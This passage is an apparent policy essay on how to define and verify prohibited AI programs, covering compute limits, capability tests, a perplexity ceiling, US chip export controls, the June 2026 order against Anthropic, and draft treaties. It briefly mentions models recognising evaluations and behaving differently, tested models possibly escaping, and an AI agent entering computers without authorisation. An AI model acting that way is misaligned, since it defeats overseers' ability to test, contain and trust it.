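Inspectors could prove some breaches of a compute limit. An undeclared hall of chips is a physical object that uses a lot of power, and finding one would prove a violation of the 16-chip rule. Proving that a particular model exceeded 10^24 FLOP is harder. The amount of computation depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of training data, and inspectors could determine only the size from the finished weights. They would need reliable logs or a continuing presence at the site, which Scher and colleagues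 propose.

The limit is a poor way to separate dangerous programs from commercial ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they chose a low figure out of caution. Companies already offer models whose training exceeded it, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A limit high enough to allow such products might also allow a small program designed to attack power grids.

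Developers can also improve a model without more training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that most AI rules assume larger pretraining runs produce more capable models, while companies have turned to letting models "reason" for longer when they answer. A limit on training computation does not count this reasoning, because it happens after training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) supports a global halt but lists which computing power to monitor during one as a question researchers still need to answer.

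### Dangerous abilities shown in tests

A rule could instead name the abilities that make a model dangerous. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed several red lines of this kind. They said no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own or substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

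The word "substantially" requires a comparison, and OpenAI supplied one in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. In July 2025 the company decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as having reached that level, but still released it with additional safeguards.

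OpenAI followed its policy, which calls for safeguards on a model rated High but doesn't forbid its release. But the decision shows why it is hard to define a prohibited program by its abilities. A model that can explain how a virus spreads is useful to vaccine researchers, and one that finds flaws in software is useful to the people who repair them. Banning every model with such abilities would outlaw products that millions of people use. Governments would come closer to what they want by banning only the models that lack adequate safeguards, but they would then need to agree on which safeguards are adequate.

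A positive test result gives inspectors strong evidence. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a bank's network, its developer can hardly deny that the model has that ability. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the inspectors may have prompted the model poorly, the developer may have handed over a weaker version, or the model may have recognized the test and behaved differently. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating them. The difference matters for sanctions because the Security Council could use a positive result to impose them but would need a negative result to know when to lift them.

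Testing is itself dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An international inspectorate would have to run similar tests, perhaps on models from developers less careful than OpenAI, while keeping them from escaping.

### Forbidden uses and behaviors

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of government, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that they would enforce. The organizers suggested prohibiting some uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or giving it control of nuclear weapons, and some behaviors of AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission. They offered these as examples and did not insist on any of them. By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement.

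Article 5 of the EU AI Act is a binding list of prohibited AI practices. Since February 2025, it has banned practices including scoring citizens by their social behavior, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

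Rules like these are fairly easy to apply, because an inspector can examine the software an employer has installed and question the staff without having to decide how intelligent the system is. They also do not restrict most commercial AI. But they barely cover the programs that worry Bengio. A government could train the most capable model in the world without engaging in any of the banned practices, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The NPT forbids most states to build nuclear weapons, whereas a ban on uses would let them build the AI equivalent as long as they promised not to use it.

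A rule against behavior, such as one prohibiting AI agents from entering other people's computers without authorization, would cover the July attack more directly, and OpenAI's own account would prove the breach. But inspectors could establish a breach only after the damage was done, and a single accident would not show that a government was running a prohibited program.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, just one use of AI, for more than ten years, and SIPRI reports that they still had no consensus definition in 2025. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition. Most other states feared that this would exempt weapons that only injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and attack targets, while others considered identification part of selection. SIPRI concludes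 that these apparently technical disputes reflect what each government wants to keep out of a future agreement. There is no reason to expect governments to be more impartial when defining which frontier models to prohibit.

### A ceiling on general ability

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers limit their models' general capabilities. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", and would let developers pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a limit that moves only after proof of safety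 could hold for a long time, though this depends on who judges the proof.

The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average loss over the passage is the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent probability would score about 0.69, and one that always gave it 90 percent would score about 0.11, so a lower score means better prediction.

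Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, though he doesn't know which ones. He suggests that developers commit to staying below a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

They might not have long to negotiate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that the score of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's window at the earlier pace and about seven weeks at the recent one.

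An inspector would first need a score that is comparable across companies, which perplexity does not yet provide. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, each with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but the companies would still need to use the same test passage, and OpenAI's comes from its own private code.

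A developer could also worsen its model's score on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would score terribly on ordinary text, because it would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter, and so it would appear to be well within the limit. They still support a perplexity limit, but think other ways of slowing development would be better.

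Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, but objected that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a measure of overall capability, while o3 scored 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

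Two other analyses suggest how large this gap is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that the capability of models with downloadable weights rose about half as fast at a given perplexity as that of the best such models overall. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same of the leading companies, but if it holds for them, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

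Kaplan would add other measures, including a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These reflect the danger more directly, but they would bring back the difficulties of testing for abilities, including models that recognize when they are being tested.

A general ceiling does not try to separate dangerous programs from commercial ones, because its supporters think the danger comes from general ability itself. Its weakness as a basis for Security Council sanctions is that it would restrict the leading developers in the United States and China first, while a reckless government some way behind them could comply without changing anything. The NPT let the permanent members keep their nuclear weapons and restricted states that had none, which made it much easier for the permanent members to enforce.

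### How much governments have agreed on

In 2025 UN member states created two bodies that might eventually help define a prohibited AI program. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence on the technology's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where all governments can discuss policy. It opened in September 2025, and the General Assembly agreed to further sessions in 2026 and 2027, according to the Arms Control Association. Neither body can adopt a binding definition, and the Dialogue's opening session did not consider military uses of AI.

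In an address to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He also asked them to work toward a multilateral framework with independent oversight. American developers had meanwhile promised in a voluntary White House accord to establish safety standards, and Altman presented the perplexity proposal as a way to help do so. These are useful beginnings, but the Council could not yet cite any of them in a sanctions resolution as it cited the nuclear exporters' lists.

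Defenders of an AI rule can fairly reply that the nuclear terms were never clear-cut either. The NPT does not define "nuclear weapon." The IAEA published its first safeguards glossary in 1980, ten years after the treaty entered into force, and the P5 (2022) were still compiling a shared glossary more than forty years later.

Experts also dispute the significant quantities themselves, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran without resolving these disputes. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Adopting the lower number would require inspections about twice as often, and the cost makes any change politically difficult. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, repeats its earlier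 proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

This reply is persuasive on precision, since governments can enforce a rule whose numbers experts reject, but it is weaker on what to measure and whether a limit stays accurate. Nuclear experts argue about how many kilograms matter but agree that inspectors should count plutonium and enriched uranium, whereas AI experts have not agreed on whether to count calculations, abilities, uses or prediction scores. Plutonium also behaves as it did in 1980, so a badly chosen limit does not get worse over time. If NRDC is right, the IAEA's figures have been about eight times too high for decades. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, a perfectly chosen compute limit would be too high by the same factor after two years.

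The Security Council could avoid part of the problem of defining a prohibited program by acting against one country at a time. It banned all enrichment in Iran, including work that Iran claimed as its right under Article IV of the NPT, so inspectors did not have to judge what the uranium was for. It could forbid a country under sanctions to run any cluster of chips above a certain size, whatever the purpose, and inspectors could check this by visiting data centers and examining electricity use. The rule would deprive hospitals and businesses of computing power they use for harmless work. Each time algorithms improved, the Council would have to vote again to lower the limit, or leave the change to a sanctions committee where any member can block it. The country could also rent chips abroad unless other governments stopped their companies from serving it.

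## US export controls on AI: restrictions without a treaty or the Council

Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a license before they sell advanced AI chips to China. These export controls are the closest existing practice to sanctions on an AI program, although they target a permanent member of the Security Council and rest only on national law. Chinese companies already get around them by renting chips abroad. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used the same body of law against an American developer, Anthropic.

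### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need an export license and for which destinations. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, but its rules apply to those chips because the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology.

In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of AI chips and the equipment needed to make them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then made slower versions for China that stayed under the limits, and BIS tightened the limits in response. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and Caixin Global's *US eases restrictions on Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026) give dates for several later steps.

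| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | licenses for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | tighter |
| October 2023 | limits extended to more chips | tighter |
| December 2024 | licenses for the fast memory that AI chips use | tighter |
| January 2025 | worldwide licensing of chips and of closed models' weights | tighter |
| April 2025 | license for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China | tighter |
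| May 2025 | end of the worldwide licensing plan | looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | looser |
| January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case | looser |

The worldwide plan of January 2025 was the most ambitious. BIS restricted exports everywhere and then offered exemptions, which would have forced foreign data center operators to report where their chips were (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025). The Trump administration abandoned the plan days before companies had to comply.

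In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which performs about six times as well as the H20. Under the rule that followed, officials review each application (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule caps total shipments to China at half of what American customers receive and requires sellers to keep unauthorized users from accessing the chips remotely (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). The government also takes a quarter of the revenue through a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers (Mayer Brown, *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

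Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, according to Euronews' *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026). Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 had arrived by November. The American conditions probably account for some of the shortfall, but the Chinese government had also been discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

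### Two allies, and China's response

A purely American ban on chipmaking equipment would have failed if Dutch and Japanese companies had kept selling theirs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies lead in several other kinds of equipment. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had withheld an export license for ASML's best machines since 2019. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to go further. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 more types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands added some of ASML's older machines in September. Neither country's rules named China. The United States had a strong bargaining position because much of this equipment contains American parts, so it could have tried to block the sales without Dutch or Japanese agreement.

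China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States replied that each government judges its own national security. In May 2023, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory chip maker. It then required licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. China produces most of the world's supply of both, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States.

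In October 2025 China announced rules on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. It copied the American method by claiming authority over goods made abroad with Chinese materials. Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended these rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Iran and North Korea had nothing comparable to rare earths that they could withhold from the states that sanctioned them.

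In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoor" security risks, according to Caixin Global. After the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again, China itself restricted imports of the chip. China's present chip shortage is therefore partly its own government's choice, presumably made to help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

### How much computing power China has

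Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks this could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory, which the December 2024 rule restricts.

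The restrictions on equipment and memory probably explain much of Huawei's weakness but less of the overall gap, because American companies also have far more money to spend. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

Smuggling has reduced the effect of the controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's computing power. Researchers can count smuggled chips either as they leave legitimate supply chains or as they are sold in China. For the first count, indictments and press investigations describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Adjusting that figure for false allegations and undetected cases gives about 530,000. For the second, multiplying the number of black-market sellers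 by their likely sales gives about 700,000. The combined estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected.

Trade statistics are also consistent with chip smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces other restricted chips to universities using Chinese government records.

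Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centers abroad, which is generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, may have used both routes. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

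On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). For years he had said there was no evidence of this. Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and had found no proof against Megaspeed, which the Justice Department is also investigating (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

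Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. It found that six models released since April 2026 contain numerical patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. The patterns show what kind of chip created the weights, and the same kind probably did the training. They can't show whether the chips were in Beijing or rented in Malaysia.

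Even so, the controls make chips harder to get. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could order the chips normally.

### What the gap between models does not measure

People often judge the controls by how far Chinese models are behind American ones. The best recent figures instead compare open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7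 months behind on cyber*).

This comparison is a poor measure of the controls. In Raschka's data, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon's access to chips is unrestricted. The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on which companies choose to publish their weights and how much they spend on those models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the gap's long-term course as more a question of economics than of ability. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models.

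The gap between Chinese and American models reveals little about the difference in their developers' hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, Chinese developers with a seventh of the Americans' computing power for training would need almost three halvings, or nearly two years, to catch up through better methods alone. They are about three months behind on Raschka's measure, so something else must be helping them. They can concentrate their chips on a few large training runs, read published American research, and train their models on the answers of American ones. Many also use chips that the controls were supposed to keep from them.

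The same problem came up in early 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that training its V3 model had cost under $6 million. Commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told a House committee that year that this claim had some merit, but he rejected the further claim that developers no longer needed many advanced chips. The figure covered only the final training run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments. DeepSeek had also used Nvidia's H800, a chip that companies could legally sell to China until October 2023.

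Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how good Chinese models would be without them, which nobody can observe. The controls have probably affected how many users Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run more than their best model's test scores. By the tests applied to UN sanctions, the United States adopted the controls easily, enforced them unevenly, and constrained China's program without stopping it.

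### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei about Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a license to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use them anywhere in the world. Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

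The letter was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it needs a license, without publishing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the use of such a letter for AI models and access to them as unprecedented. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) identified the provision as section 744.22(b) of the export rules, which concerns goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The government combined this provision with its rules on "deemed exports", under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it.

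Lutnick justified the restrictions by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). But he did not explain why this danger required the restrictions (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)), and Anthropic said his letter gave no specifics. Rasser reports that the letter followed a day of hurried contacts. Amazon's security researchers had apparently found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary.

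In late June the department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards and releases (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security risks.

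Critics doubted that the order was legal. When someone in Paris types a question to a model on an American server, the software stays in the United States, so it isn't obvious that anyone has exported it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending laws on transferring technology to cover merely using it. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) points out that the government had not published the order, which made it harder for outsiders to judge.

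Critics also complained about the procedure. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global (2026)). Rasser objects that the government acted on one company's claim about another without any standard way of checking it. Some people suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had been in a public dispute with Anthropic since March over limits on military use of its models. Rasser's argument does not depend on that suspicion. He wants Congress to create an agency to review all developers' models under the same rules.

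The government had a voluntary testing framework. Under an executive order issued the same month, developers can give officials access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in October an article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, described the arrangement as licensing in practice. Developers that had seen Anthropic's models go offline had a strong reason to volunteer.

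The order did something the Security Council could not have done without American consent. But it restricted only who could use the models. Anthropic was free to keep training, and by September it had released a more capable successor, Fable 5.1.

The order also could not keep such abilities from foreigners for long. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than five months after the letter, and by Raschka's measure the model was already better than Fable 5. That measure reflects general ability, and the cybersecurity gap is wider. But GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

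### How the controls compare with UN sanctions

UN sanctions bind every member state, but the chip controls rest only on US law and similar laws passed by allies. Reselling a restricted chip is legal in China, so officials there can present smuggling as ordinary trade that a rival has tried to forbid. By contrast, China had voted for the sanctions on North Korea that it failed to enforce.

Malaysia and Thailand have no international duty to enforce American chip rules, and the United States relies mainly on companies' fear of losing American supplies. A Council resolution would create a legal duty, but governments can neglect it, as China and Russia have with North Korean workers. The two methods would probably work best together. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while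 each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If the Council imposed a chip embargo on a small country, a few governments could cut off most of the supply at the source.

Both American measures were imprecise. The chip rules sort chips by performance, so they affect a Chinese hospital in the same way as a military laboratory. The order to Anthropic named two models and did not restrict Americans, but Americans lost access anyway. The Council can be more precise. It froze the assets of named Iranian companies, for example, though its later bans on North Korean trade were as broad as the American measures.

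The United States can reverse its controls much more easily than the Council can lift sanctions, because no other government has a veto. This was useful with Anthropic, where the government dropped the restrictions within three weeks of imposing them, once the company had made commitments. The Council told Iran in resolution 1737 what it had to do to have the sanctions suspended, but the United States has not told China what change in its AI development would end the chip controls. It has instead relaxed them during trade talks and in return for a share of sales, much as it dropped most of its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it wanted other things from them.

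### A future norm, or a contest between rivals

Supporters of the controls can argue that international rules often start with a few suppliers, as the nuclear exporters' lists did. The chip controls have produced technical definitions, licensing offices and some experience of catching smugglers. Belfield thinks the controls could form the basis of a nonproliferation agreement for chips. The order to Anthropic might also help, since it shows the United States will restrain one of its own leading companies when it sees a security risk.

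But the nuclear exporters' group included the Soviet Union from the beginning, while the chip controls mainly target China. A closer precedent for these controls is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom probably slowed Soviet industry, but the Soviet Union never accepted its rules, and the members dissolved it in 1994.

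American politicians also describe the controls as part of a competition. The Senate titled its December hearing "Protecting America's AI Advantage", and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she wanted to rein in AI development generally, but she too justified the controls as a way to keep American technology from China's military. A government that believed China's AI program was too dangerous to supply would also struggle to explain why a 25 percent payment made the sale acceptable.

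The evidence so far favors the view that the controls reflect rivalry rather than a norm. A norm needs a rule the other side could follow, but China could make its AI models much safer and still not qualify for more chips. Even the order to Anthropic aimed to keep American models from foreigners, so Chinese officials have little reason to see it as a limit the United States accepted for itself. That could change if the United States published the standard it applied to Fable 5 and offered to lift restrictions on any country whose developers met it.

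## Proposed agreements that would set the AI rules first

The American chip controls give China no rule to follow, but several researchers have proposed ways to settle the rules for AI before a crisis. One proposal is a treaty that bans large training runs everywhere, and another offers chips in exchange for inspections. A third relies on the great powers' threats to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, rather than on a treaty between them. All three would make outlier programs easier to identify, but they would work less well when the program belongs to the United States or China.

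### A ban that would bind the leaders too

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their November 2025 draft treaty has fifteen articles. Article I bans every party from developing artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out "the destruction of humanity".

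No inspector could safely test for superintelligence, so in practice the main offense is training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the draft's limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. A developer over the limit could not dispute its purpose the way Iran has disputed the purpose of its enrichment plants.

Article IV sets a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, for further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the main limit, and anyone can download many of them. For a new run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve it in writing. A Brazilian company training a medium-sized model would therefore need American and Chinese permission, unless the treaty's technical body had exempted that kind of work.

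Articles V to X deal with verification. Within 120 days, each government would move all its larger groups of chips into declared sites and hand over a register of them. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. To enforce a limit of 16, they rely heavily on sales records and whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum.

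The weak point is the treaty's Executive Council, which would at first have only two members, the United States and China. Both must agree before inspectors can search a suspected site at short notice. Scher and colleagues model these searches on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a search goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under the draft, the United States or China could block a search of its own territory with a single vote, much as it can veto a Security Council resolution. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, which Article X protects from interference.

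Governments that did not join would automatically become outliers. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, though outliers could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Members could impose this embargo without the Security Council, because the main suppliers would presumably be members.

If one member accused another of a breach, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from hacking to military strikes on data centers. Article XII lists an appeal to the UN Security Council among the steps to try first, except in an emergency. Any member with "credible evidence" could also act alone, and the others would promise not to retaliate.

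The legal basis for striking non-members is doubtful. The draft cites self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Israel also claimed self-defense when it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Members can promise not to object to strikes on one another, but that promise doesn't bind a state that never joined. On the usual reading of the Charter, bombing such a state's data center would be lawful only with the Council's authorization.

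The draft borrows much of its language from the NPT but is stricter in several places.

| | NPT | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have the forbidden technology | five states | nobody |
| Notice before leaving | 3 months | 12 months |
| What a departing state gives up | nothing specified | its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
| Who can change the treaty | a majority of parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states | the Executive Council |
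| Whom a change binds | states that ratify it | every party |

A state that left the agreement could still face protective actions. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for this, but admit that they did not stop its nuclear program.

If China broke the limit, it could veto any finding against itself in the Executive Council, so the United States would have to choose between doing nothing, imposing its own sanctions, and attacking data centers in a nuclear-armed country. China would face the same choice if the United States cheated. Scher and colleagues suggest avoiding this choice by building the penalty into the hardware. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently disable its chips, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licenses. No vote could block such a penalty, but each government would be giving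 its main rival the power to shut down much of its AI industry. Scher and colleagues also think that secure controls on chips may need another two to five years of development.

They accept that neither government is worried enough to sign, and outline a gradual approach that starts with joint declarations and secure communication. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is one such step, but it falls far short of allowing inspectors into data centers.

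### Chips in exchange for inspections

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, governments would regulate their own AI developers, for example by requiring risk assessments before the largest training runs and independent tests before release. The agreement itself would not prohibit any particular amount of training. An International AI Agency would check that governments were regulating their developers, and only countries it found compliant could import the latest AI chips in large numbers. Belfield takes this idea from Article III of the NPT, under which members may export nuclear material to other states only if it will be under safeguards.

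The suppliers have leverage because chips go out of date quickly. A country that bought thousands last year will need newer ones to keep up, so suppliers can put pressure on it without recovering the chips it already has. If the country returns to compliance, suppliers can resume sales. These restrictions would affect few ordinary buyers, since Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

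Belfield uses the term "compute haven" for an outlier in this scheme, a country that attracts developers by not regulating them, as tax havens attract money. He thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy chips on a large scale, might resent being denied them until they adopted proper rules. The agreement could work well against such a country without the Security Council, because so few companies make the chips that refusing to sell them is much easier to organize than a UN embargo.

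The agreement would be much less useful against either leading power. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, with China left out because of the existing chip controls, fears of spying and general hostility. China could in principle gain access to chips by complying, which is more than the current controls offer, but it would have to open its data centers to an agency run by its rivals. If it then broke the rules, it would lose access to chips that it already buys only in small numbers or through smugglers.

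American companies design most of these chips, so nobody could easily withhold them from the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands have some theoretical leverage as suppliers, but both depend on the United States for their defense. Belfield would eventually like a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to carry out frontier training, in which case the rule would be hardest to enforce against the country leading that work.

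### Sabotage as a substitute for punishment

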